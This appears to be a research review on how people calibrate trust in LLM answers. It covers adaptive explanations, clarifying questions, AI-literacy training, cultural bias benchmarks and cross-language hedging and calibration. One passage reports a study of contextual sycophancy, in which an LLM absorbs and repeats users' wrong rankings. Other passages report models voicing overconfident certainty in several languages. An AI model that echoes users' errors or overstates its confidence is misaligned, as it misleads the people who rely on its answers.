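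People's trust ratings helped predict their next mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

In the adaptive version, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer when the user's trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with reasons its answer might be wrong. Supporting explanations reduced underreliance at low trust by 13–31%, depending on the task and the AI, and counter-explanations reduced overreliance at high trust by 10–23%. Both also improved people's final decisions. Showing the same explanations all the time was less effective, and the doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations.

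When trust was high, pausing for 10 seconds after showing the advice reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice, didn't help. Only the pause gave people time to consider the advice. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could answer, so part of their benefit may have come from the extra time.

The researchers then tried the method with a real but small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. When their trust was low or high, people made the right decision 67.8% of the time with adaptive help and 58.4% without it. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

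The way the program produced counter-explanations may have contributed to this result. It generated ten answers to each question and showed a counter-explanation only if at least one answer disagreed with the majority, so a counter-explanation was also a sign that the model was unsure. Comparing only moments of low or high trust is also a problem, because the help can change people's trust. These moments may therefore involve different people and questions in the two groups, even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

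Outside the laboratory, a chatbot can't ask for a trust rating after every answer, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from what had happened so far. They tested five methods. One used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions, and another used the difference between the AI's accuracy and the user's. A third kept a running score that rose after each right answer and fell after each wrong one:

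$$\tau_t = r(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the estimated trust after question $t$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $a_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The value of $r$ sets how much the latest result counts. If $r$ is 0.2, one error lowers an estimate of 0.5 to 0.2. A fourth method also used the AI's stated confidence, and the fifth was a statistical model trained on 45 other sessions.

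The estimates correlated at only 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust people reported. Their F1 scores for detecting low or high trust, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were no higher than 0.5. A method that scores 0.5 might miss half of the moments of low or high trust and be wrong about half of those it flags. The estimates relied mainly on whether answers had been right, but two people can react differently to the same error. In most real conversations nobody reveals the right answer, so even this information would be missing.

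Adaptive help also raises an ethical problem, because the system withholds reasons to doubt its answer from users who don't seem to trust it enough to need them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

### Clarifying questions

LLMs increasingly ask users about their preferences before answering, which can make answers more useful but can also make people less careful with them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first. Each person then received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

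| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers whose error people pointed out | 38% | 30% |

All but the last of these differences were statistically significant. Some of the increase in accepted correct answers was a real benefit, because the answers followed the preferences people had just stated and fewer people asked for changes as a matter of taste. But acceptance of flawed answers rose by almost as much.

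People were most likely to miss errors in the parts of the answer that the questions had covered. For example, someone buying a smart lock might say she wants to install it herself. The answer recommends a lock she can install, but it takes two weeks to arrive and she needs it within one. People accepted 60% of answers with this kind of error and 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they didn't report more trust in the assistant. The design can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of reading an answer that matches one's preferences, because every answer that followed a question also matched the user's preferences. A developer could have the system recheck the user's requirements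 in the parts of the decision it asked about.

### Teaching users about an LLM's limits

Training could help people judge any chatbot, even one whose developer has added no safeguards. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail, with practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

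Pupils who had attended used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They also used slightly fewer of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%). The larger drop for poor prompts suggests that they had become more selective, but the difference between the two drops wasn't significant, so they may have become warier of all suggestions. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence that they could tell good from poor, because these depended significantly more on whether the prompt had been good than the other pupils' judgements did. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

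The school's timetable, not chance, determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also didn't teach or test checking facts against other sources.

A lesson about an LLM's mistakes can act like a blanket warning, lowering trust in every answer without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Other results on training are less encouraging than the workshop's. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, cited by Clerc and colleagues, a short AI literacy lesson "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". Buçinca and colleagues report that in medicine, forcing people to think when they make a decision has improved diagnoses more than teaching them about errors in advance.

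Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied what happens when a user's own mistake enters the LLM's advice. Both the advice and the user's final answer got worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the LLM less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but it didn't stop their errors from spreading into its replies. The researchers conclude that training alone may not be enough.

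More specific lessons might work better. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines a method that looks for groups of questions an LLM often gets wrong and teaches users not to rely on it for those. A 2023 attempt hadn't made people more accurate. The paper found that such groups do exist for the models and questions it studied, so the 2023 failure doesn't rule out the approach. But the groups have to be identified accurately, or users would learn to avoid the LLM for questions it answers well.

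### Wrong answers caught, right answers lost and effort

The table shows how each method changed people's responses, in percentage points. The studies used different tasks and measures, so small differences between rows mean little. The workshop isn't included because it didn't measure acceptance of right and wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Effort for the user |
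|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, reasoning | +12 | +5 | Almost none |
| Disclaimer, beans | +8 | −6 | Almost none |
| Highlighting, reasoning | +18 | −14 | Longer reading |
| Highlighting, beans | +3 | 0 | Longer reading |
| Hints, reasoning | +19 | −8 | Much longer reading |
| Hints, beans | +16 | −35 | Nearly double the relative time |
| Cognitive forcing, meals | +16 | About −5 | A click, a 30-second wait or a first answer |
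| Adaptive help, science questions | +14 at high trust | +21 at low trust | Extra reading and a trust rating after each question |
| Clarifying questions, everyday decisions | −13 | +15 | Two questions, then less time checking |

Whether a gain in one column is worth a loss in the other depends on how often the LLM is wrong when it disagrees with the user. On the reasoning questions, highlighting would improve people's choices only if the advice were unhelpful in more than about 44% of disagreements. For hints, the threshold is about 30% on the reasoning questions and 69% on the beans. On the reasoning questions, if the advice were unhelpful in 10% of disagreements, highlighting would lead to about 11 more bad choices per 100 disagreements. Methods that make people more cautious about every answer therefore become harder to justify as LLMs improve, except where accepting a wrong answer does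 much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Only adaptive help and the disclaimer on the reasoning questions improved both counts. Adaptive help improved them more, but it depends on trust ratings that chatbots don't have and can't yet estimate well. A disclaimer is the easiest method to use, though its benefit appeared on only one of the two tasks and may fade as people get used to it. Training takes more time at the start but none for each answer afterwards, so even a small improvement could justify two hours of training if it lasted. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, which is too soon to show whether it does.

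## How does cultural bias in training make an LLM less reliable for some users?

How much these methods help depends on how often the LLM is wrong, which differs between users. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on everyday life in different countries. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 79% of the questions about France in French, but only 31% of those about Morocco in Arabic. If a French user and a Moroccan user trusted it equally on such questions, at least one of them would be badly calibrated.

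### How the bias gets in

Most training text comes from the web, where some languages and cultures take up far more space than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of rare knowledge, explains why models learn rare facts less reliably. Each passage adjusts the model slightly, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents is reinforced many times, while a rare fact produces only a few small adjustments that later text can undo. Kalai and colleagues' result on birthdays gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose 5% of the facts about one country's customs appear only once in the training text, compared with 40% for another country. If the same reasoning holds within each country, a freshly pretrained model would get at least about 5% of the facts wrong for the first country and 40% for the second.

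The way models split text into tokens makes this worse. Common English words usually get one token each, while words in less common languages break into several fragments, which are harder to learn from. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) summarises research by Naous and Xu, which found that models also had trouble with frequent Arabic names and terms that have several meanings. The first name Karim, for example, is also the word for "generous". The gap between Arab and Western items was smaller when the researchers tested the models in English.

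Text in a language may also contain little about the people who speak it. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected place names with Arabic labels from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. About 9,500 were in North America, 1,500 in Europe and 1,000 in the Arab world. They also analysed six collections of Arabic training text and concluded that Western content in them may be a major cause of bias. A developer could therefore add a lot of Arabic text without adding much about Arab life.

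Post-training teaches a model the preferences of the people who write and rate example answers. Badhe and colleagues cite research that found models trained on human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) suspect that most of a model's values enter at this stage, because the web is too large for a developer to manipulate much. But unmanipulated web text can also bias a model, and developers disclose too little about post-training for outsiders to tell whether a bias came from the web text or from post-training.

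A model can carry habits from English into other languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that models trained mainly on English turn other languages into English-like representations in their middle layers before producing text in the user's language. The dominant language isn't always English. In *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026), Claude sometimes reasoned partly in Russian when asked questions in Kazakh.

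Finally, many questions depend on a culture that the user doesn't name, so the model has to infer it. Naous and colleagues tried one Arabic prompt about someone going for a drink after Islamic prayers. Models suggested alcohol, although in the Arab world the phrase often means coffee or tea.

### Errors, values and stereotypes

"Cultural bias" covers several faults. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review, describes one study that defines it as worse performance on non-Western data, another that defines it as misrepresenting people's values or identity, and a third that gives examples but no definition. Three faults matter to a user deciding how far to trust an answer, and reliability means something different for each.

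Reliability here means accuracy. A chatbot that names the wrong everyday snack for Moroccan schoolchildren, for example, has made a factual error.

Bias in values is harder to identify than factual error. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her nearby, no fact makes "put your career first" right or wrong. The advice is reliable for her if it rests on values she holds, or at least makes its assumptions clear enough for her to reject them. She could know exactly how accurate the chatbot is on factual questions and still not know which values it favours.

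Stereotyped description is a fault in a pattern of answers, and a single answer may show nothing wrong. Naous and colleagues had models write Arabic stories about characters with Arab and Western names, then compared how often each adjective appeared. Their measure was an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_W/(1-p_W)}{p_A/(1-p_A)}$$

$p_W$ is the chance that an adjective appears in stories about characters with Western names, and $p_A$ is the same for Arab names. If "poor" appeared in 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, the ratio would be about 0.26, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In the actual stories, "poor" was more typical of Arab characters and "wealthy" of Western ones, and many Arab characters were born into "a poor and modest family". A story about a poor boy called Ahmed isn't false, and someone who asks for only one story can't detect the pattern. Reliability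 here means that the descriptions vary as much as the people they describe.

### What BLEnD and CAMeL measure

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of everyday cultural knowledge, covers 16 countries and regions. Local people wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. The researchers turned these into 500 templates and inserted each country's name. At least five people from each place then answered without using search engines or an LLM. A model's short answer counts as right if it matches any of theirs, so "right" means something a local person would say. On average, only about three in five people gave the most popular answer to a question.

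In 2024, models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD to more countries and languages for a competition in 2026. On the new material, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%. Its scores depended on both the country and the language of the question:

| Questions about | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
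| France | 78.6% (French) | 67.4% |
| Japan | 66.4% (Japanese) | 54.0% |
| Egypt | 64.6% (Arabic) | 58.2% |
| Singapore | 65.2% (Tamil) | 85.2% |
| Ireland | 41.0% (Irish) | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka | 38.6% (Tamil) | 47.4% |
| Morocco | 31.2% (Arabic) | 43.4% |

The quality of an LLM's answers depends on both the language of the question and the country it is about. Questions asked in Tamil get far better answers about Singapore than about Sri Lanka, and questions about Ireland get much better answers in English than in Irish. Questions about France, Japan and Egypt got better answers in the local language. The 2024 study found a similar split, with the local language doing better where the web has plenty of text in it and English doing better elsewhere.

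GPT-4.1 did much better on multiple-choice questions than on short-answer ones, averaging about 93%. The wrong options were answers from other countries, and picking the Moroccan answer from a list is easier than producing it. Chatbot users rarely supply a list, so the short-answer scores are closer to what they experience.

The program that scores short answers looks for matching words, so it can reject a good answer in a different form. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, their rating was 18 percentage points higher than the program's. Scores on the original questions may be too high, because BLEnD has been public since 2024 and developers may have trained on it. Some entries got every question about China right. The competition's best short-answer system used GPT-5.2, and stronger models have appeared since, so current chatbots may do better.

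Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to the questions in the BLEnD benchmark. Asking what people in Greece do on New Year's Day invites a cliché, and swapping country names can produce nonsense, such as a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China. The questions also name the country, which real users seldom do, so BLEnD may miss the errors a model makes when it has to guess the user's culture.

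These low scores don't mean leading models fail to understand the languages. Sapenov and Savelka gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 25 school questions in reading and mathematics in 43 languages. With high reasoning effort, both models scored between 88% and 100% in every language. Each question was worth four percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little. Reading questions come with the text needed to answer them, and mathematics is the same everywhere, but questions about daily life depend on facts the model must already have learned.

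Naous and colleagues built CAMeL to test how well a model adapts to context in Arabic. They took Twitter posts and replaced a name, dish or other item with a blank. Only an Arab item fits in 250 of the resulting prompts, while an item from any culture fits in the other 378. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to Arab and Western items. Models often favoured Western items even in prompts that only an Arab item suited, though most of the 16 models studied date from 2023 or earlier.

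Later models still make this mistake. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine Asian languages and tested open models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Gemma families. The models gave a Western item the higher probability in 30–40% of cases, even when the context called for an Asian one. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the context helped, but not much. The test is hard to run on the chatbots most people use because many commercial models don't provide the probabilities it needs.

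### Whose values does a model express by default?

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures on six dimensions. Individualism, for example, is how far people put their own goals before the group's, and power distance is how far they accept inequality between the more and less powerful. Each model answered 50 times, as if it were 50 people. For each of six countries, the researchers then added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's.

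When no culture was specified, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two versions of DeepSeek were closest to the United States. The closest match was DeepSeek-V3.1, which comes from a Chinese company. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries.

Negru and colleagues asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements, taken from the debating website Kialo rather than a questionnaire. Agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned", for example, counts as low power distance, one of six cultural dimensions in the study. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people do in surveys. Changing the prompt language between English and Chinese usually made no significant difference.

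This seems to contradict Luther and Brown's finding that DeepSeek resembles the United States, but Negru and colleagues based their main comparison only on statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. When all the statements were included, DeepSeek again differed from Chinese survey results on several dimensions, while Qwen, the other Chinese model, followed them. Together, the studies suggest that a model's home country is a poor guide to its values, so a user in China can't assume that a Chinese chatbot shares the values that surveys find there.

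A strong objection to scoring models on Hofstede's dimensions is that the scores are national averages, so a model that matched the French average could still suit few French people. Branco and colleagues also argue that such surveys miss what people regard as their own culture. For example, Portuguese people of every level of education love fado music, but statistics on values wouldn't show this.

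The arithmetic is also fragile. Luther and Brown calculate power distance as

$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

where $m_{07}$ is the average answer to question 7 and $C$ is a constant. Answers run from 1 to 5, so a shift of half a point on question 7 moves the score by 17.5 points. An average difference of less than 15 points per dimension is enough for Luther and Brown to call a match strong. They report that most of the variation in each dimension came from one or two questions.

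It is also unclear what would count as a mismatch. Negru and colleagues suggest that Qwen's acceptance of hierarchy may reflect Confucian tradition and DeepSeek's rejection of it may reflect socialist ideals, so both validly represent China. That may be true, but if high and low scores can both be Chinese, no score on this dimension could show that a model fails to match Chinese culture. The labels are also a problem, because the four tested models were used to label what agreement with each statement meant, and the people who checked a sample came from the United States and Europe.

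A model's survey answers may not predict the advice it gives. Negru and colleagues describe earlier work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models could tell opposing cultural values apart but didn't apply them consistently when advising people from different countries.

### A model's confidence also depends on the language

When a model is less accurate in one language, its confidence often doesn't fall to match, which makes the lower accuracy harder for users to cope with. Zhou and colleagues tested eight families of small and medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 was less well calibrated outside English, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.231 in 14 other languages, compared with 0.046 in English. Its confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.64 outside English, compared with 0.80 in English.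 This gap in AUROC appeared in all eight families.

Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A low expected calibration error (ECE) can also mislead. Llama 3's ECE in Yoruba was only 0.082, but it got 27% of the four-option questions right, barely better than guessing. Its low confidence was appropriate but did little to show which answers were right.

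Training on more languages seems to make calibration more even across languages. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between English and other languages was 0.055 for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29 languages, and 0.016 for Qwen3, which was trained on 119. The two models differ in other ways, so language coverage may not be the only cause.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared 23 open models in seven languages. The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Language still made a difference after adjusting for accuracy, so lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap is in the models themselves, separate from any differences in how speakers of each language interpret hedges.

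*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026), the comparison covering the most methods, found more encouraging results. It tested nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in 22 languages. When the question stayed in the original language but the model reasoned in English, the gap between widely used and less common languages closed. The paper concludes that models mostly understand the less common languages but are weaker at generating text in them. For larger models, the best estimates came from asking the model how sure it was, which ordinary users can try.

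However, reasoning in English may not suit every question. In *MlingConf*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that English gave the best confidence estimates on general questions, but the local language gave better ones on questions tied to a particular society or place. A chatbot that always reasoned in English might therefore become better calibrated on physics but worse on local customs.

### Carrying trust from one language to another

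These differences create a risk for anyone who uses an LLM in more than one language or asks about more than one country. For example, a Singaporean might ask a chatbot 40 questions about Singapore in English and find 34 of the answers right. If she started from eight right answers out of ten, as in the earlier estimate of recovery after errors, she would now expect 84% of its answers to be right. If she then asked about Sri Lanka in Tamil, and the chatbot did as well as GPT-4.1 did on BLEnD, 39% of its answers would be right.

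If she counts all the answers together, she will need about 150 more, each checked by someone else, before her estimate falls below 50%. If she treats Sri Lanka as a new subject and starts again from the same initial estimate, she will need about 27. Her first 40 answers gave her good evidence about one use of the chatbot, but including them slows her learning about another.

Users may carry trust they built in one language over to another, but this is an inference from how models perform, because the benchmark studies measured models and not their users. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, errors in one subject also made people more cautious in another, which makes the inference plausible. But that experiment took place in one language and concerned lost trust. A direct test would let people learn a model's accuracy in one language and then measure how far they rely on it in another.

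These benchmarks also can't measure whether people trust a model less when they notice cultural bias. Naous and colleagues expect users to find poor portrayals of their culture upsetting, but they didn't measure trust. Many people in Ryser and colleagues' survey said that hallucinations had lowered their trust, and an obvious mistake about someone's home town might do the same.

The effect probably depends on who is asking. A Moroccan will often recognise a wrong answer about Moroccan breakfasts, while a Canadian planning a trip there probably won't. If so, factual errors about less documented cultures would lower trust mainly among people who already know the answers, and outsiders would keep relying on the wrong ones. Bias in values may be harder to notice, since advice with unstated assumptions can look neutral. The linguist Christopher Jenks criticises this apparent impartiality.

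### What reduces the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which culture to assume. When Luther and Brown did this, seven of the eight models moved closer to the requested countries overall, but results for individual countries were less reliable. Prompting for India reduced the total distance by 22%, while prompting for Iran made almost no difference. When prompted for France, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. A French user who names her country may therefore wrongly believe she has corrected the bias.

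Several copies of a model can also debate an answer from different cultural viewpoints. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o on CAMeL's 378 neutral prompts, and GPT-5 judged 366 of the answers unbiased. But an LLM judge may share the bias it is meant to detect, and neutral prompts don't test whether a model can pick an Arab item when the context requires one.

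Giving a model local information helps for some regions and languages but hurts for others. The winning short-answer team in the 2026 BLEnD competition supplied GPT-5.2 with passages from a collection of regional knowledge. Its average score was 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1's with a simple prompt. It did better in Basque (56% compared with 46%) and on Ecuador in Spanish (70% compared with 53%), but worse on Singapore in Tamil (51% compared with 65%). Another team found that retrieved passages improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made answers about Britain and the United States worse. The team suggested retrieving information only when the model isn't confident, which would require the model's confidence to be calibrated in each language.

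Training on local data can have a larger effect. In the 2024 BLEnD study, HyperCLOVA X, a model from the South Korean company Naver, did better than GPT-4 on questions about North Korea. But the content of the training text matters as well as its language, since CAMeL also found Western bias in models trained only on Arabic.

Developers can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. Zhou and colleagues found that for most languages other than English, layers shortly before the last one gave better-calibrated confidence than the last layer. Choosing the best layers for each language reduced calibration error in every model they tested. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trains a probe to estimate confidence in one language and applies it to others, which could help with languages that have few questions with known answers to train on.

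People who know the language and culture need to test all of these remedies. Sapenov and Savelka noticed Claude's switch to Russian only because one of them speaks both Kazakh and Russian, and they warn that similar switches in other languages could go undetected. Translating an existing test isn't enough. Branco and colleagues recommend having local people write questions about what they consider their own culture, without naming the country. A test they built this way distinguished models fine-tuned for the culture from otherwise similar models. They say tests of encyclopedic facts do this poorly because every model has trained on the same web pages.

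## Do language and culture change how users read an LLM's answers?

Even if a model hedged at the right moments in every language, speakers of different languages might respond to the hedges differently. Linguists have found that English and French speakers tend to use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners such as "definitely", and Japanese speakers hedge by default. Someone who hears "I think" in almost every sentence has little reason to treat it as a warning.

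### Hedges in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models express certainty and how people respond. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt asked the models to include a phrase expressing their certainty (an epistemic marker) with each answer, and gave ten examples, half certain and half uncertain. Three people per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers grouped the phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

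The models broadly followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak, while in English 96% were moderate or strong. Strong markers made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were still wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin.

The researchers measured reliance with the method from *Rel-A.I.*, in which people see only the opening words of an answer and choose whether to rely on it or look it up. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and left out Mandarin because the models produced so few weak markers in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English, such as the capital of Kiribati, and 30 in the other language. Comparing the same person's choices in two languages reduces the risk of mistaking a group's general trust for an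 effect of language.

Japanese speakers relied more on weak, moderate and strong markers in Japanese than in English. German speakers relied less on strengtheners in German than in English, and French speakers treated French and English markers about the same.

The Japanese result shows that how unsure a phrase sounds doesn't determine how much people rely on it. One of GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in Japanese was "X da to omou" ("I think it's X"). Japanese raters placed it near the bottom of the certainty scale, yet other Japanese speakers relied on such phrases more than on weak English ones. The nearest French and German phrases, "Je pense que c'est X" and "Ich denke, dass es X ist", counted as moderate.

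### The overreliance-risk calculation

Rathi and colleagues combine the two halves of their study into one measure:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strong}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strong})$$

We can estimate how many wrong answers people accept by multiplying how often they rely on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47% in English and 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72% in Japanese. Out of 100 strongly worded answers, people would therefore accept about seven wrong ones in English and 12 in Japanese.

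| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a strengthener | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that are wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers that are wrong | 37.98% | 62.68% | 76.79% | 69.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: overreliance risk | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

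More than half of GPT-4o's gap between Japanese and English comes from the model's errors rather than from how people read its wording. If people had relied on Japanese strengtheners only as often as on English ones, the Japanese risk would still have been 9.9%.

Rathi and colleagues argue that Japanese users' readiness to discount hedges cancels out the benefit of the model's extra hedging. Their risk measure can't show this, because it covers only strongly worded answers and ignores how common those are. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted is a sum over the kinds of marker $m$:

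$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) = \sum_m P(m) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid m) \times P(\text{rely} \mid m)$$

In English, 42% of GPT-4o's markers were strong, and 7.47% of the answers with strong markers were errors that people accept. Such errors therefore make up 0.42 × 7.47% = 3.1% of all answers with a marker. In Japanese, 59% of markers were weak, so at most 41% were strong. The Japanese figure would be 4.8% if 41% were strong, and would match the English figure if only 27% were. A full comparison would also need to include the errors that came with weak and moderate markers.

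The calculation has other limits:

- The two factors come from different questions. The error rates are for multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, while the reliance rates are for geography trivia. People may rely on a confident phrase more or less often when the subject is medicine.
- Multiplying the factors assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That was true by design in the game, because players never saw the answer. Real users do, and some wrong answers look wrong. If Japanese speakers accepted only half of the wrong answers with strong wording, the risk would fall to 7.4%, about the same as the English figure.
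- Only five phrases represent all the strengtheners in each language, so a different five might have given a different rate.
- The English reliance rate is an average over all three bilingual groups. The French rate is 12 points lower, although French speakers treated French and English markers about the same, so much of that difference probably comes from who took part.
- GPT-4o followed the instruction to include a marker in only 29% of its English answers, compared with 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers discarded the rest. The error rates therefore describe a selected part of its answers.

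The measure also leaves out plain statements such as "The answer is...", which models usually produce unless asked for a marker. People relied on these statements even more than on strengtheners, though German and French speakers did so less in their own language than in English.

All three models are now old, and a more accurate model would lower the risk even if people read its words the same way. If a model were wrong in 3% of its strongly worded Japanese answers, the same reliance rate would give a risk of 2.4%. Reliance may also have changed, now that many more people use chatbots regularly.

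### Do newer studies find the same differences?

Nobody seems to have repeated the bilingual reliance task with newer models. Liu and Cohan's 2026 study of epistemic markers covered GPT-5 but left other cultural settings to future work. In the closest follow-up, Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages read short answers written by GPT-5 mini. For each answer, the raters gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to convey.

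Speakers of different languages differed significantly in how they read phrases about certainty, most of all for phrases expressing very low or very high certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than others to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. Japanese raters also disagreed more with one another. Their ranges split into separate clusters for 25% of phrases, compared with 14% in English. One such phrase means "I can't assert it, but it may be A". Some raters took its double hedge as almost no confidence, while others took it as moderate doubt.

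The Japanese results of the two studies may be compatible, even though one group judged strong phrases to be less certain and the other relied on them more. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, not whether the reader would act on its answer. A reader who is used to hedging might hear less certainty in a phrase and still consider it enough to act on.

These differences are also hard to attribute to the readers alone. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so its "low confidence" phrases in Italian may be stronger than its English ones. Each language had only seven to ten raters after exclusions. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a very sure phrase a minimum below 40% or a very unsure one a maximum above 60%, which removed three of the ten Hindi speakers. This rule removes careless raters, but it could also remove people who read such phrases unusually,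 so the real differences could be larger than the reported ones.

Culture may also affect how people respond to a chatbot's manner. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally at varying speeds, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version was neutral and factual.

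People found the first version more humanlike and wrote more to it, but they didn't trust it more. In a game with a real reward, they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. Within countries, humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while one of the humanlike versions lowered it in Japan.

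The overall result is much stronger evidence than the results for individual countries. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the country analysis made 108 comparisons (six outcomes for three humanlike versions in six countries), of which about five would look significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The game also measured how willing people were to entrust points to a chatbot, so it can't show whether they accepted more of its wrong answers.

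### Trust from country to country

Surveys find large differences in trust between countries. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries about whether they had used an LLM for emotional support. The 1,343 who had done so then answered questions about trust and privacy, such as whether the chatbot was honest about its limits.

| | Had used an LLM for emotional support | Users' average trust and privacy score (1–5) |
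|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 59.0% | 4.30 |
| United States | 31.5% | 4.14 |
| France | 20.2% | 3.67 |
| Germany | 24.6% | 3.65 |
| Italy | 29.2% | 3.63 |
| Spain | 49.0% | 3.60 |
| Netherlands | 20.8% | 3.49 |

The national samples differed. People aged 25 to 34 made up 45% of the British respondents but only 12% of the French ones, and users of that age reported more trust than older users. Trust was also higher among people who were religious, had a partner or placed themselves near the top of the social ladder. After the researchers adjusted for these traits, trust was still higher in Britain and the United States than in the other countries.

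After the analysis adjusted for demographics, country accounted for about 6% of the remaining variation in trust. Most of the other 94% is variation between people that neither country nor demographics explains, so the low figure is not evidence that demographics matter most, although Amat-Lefort and colleagues read it that way.
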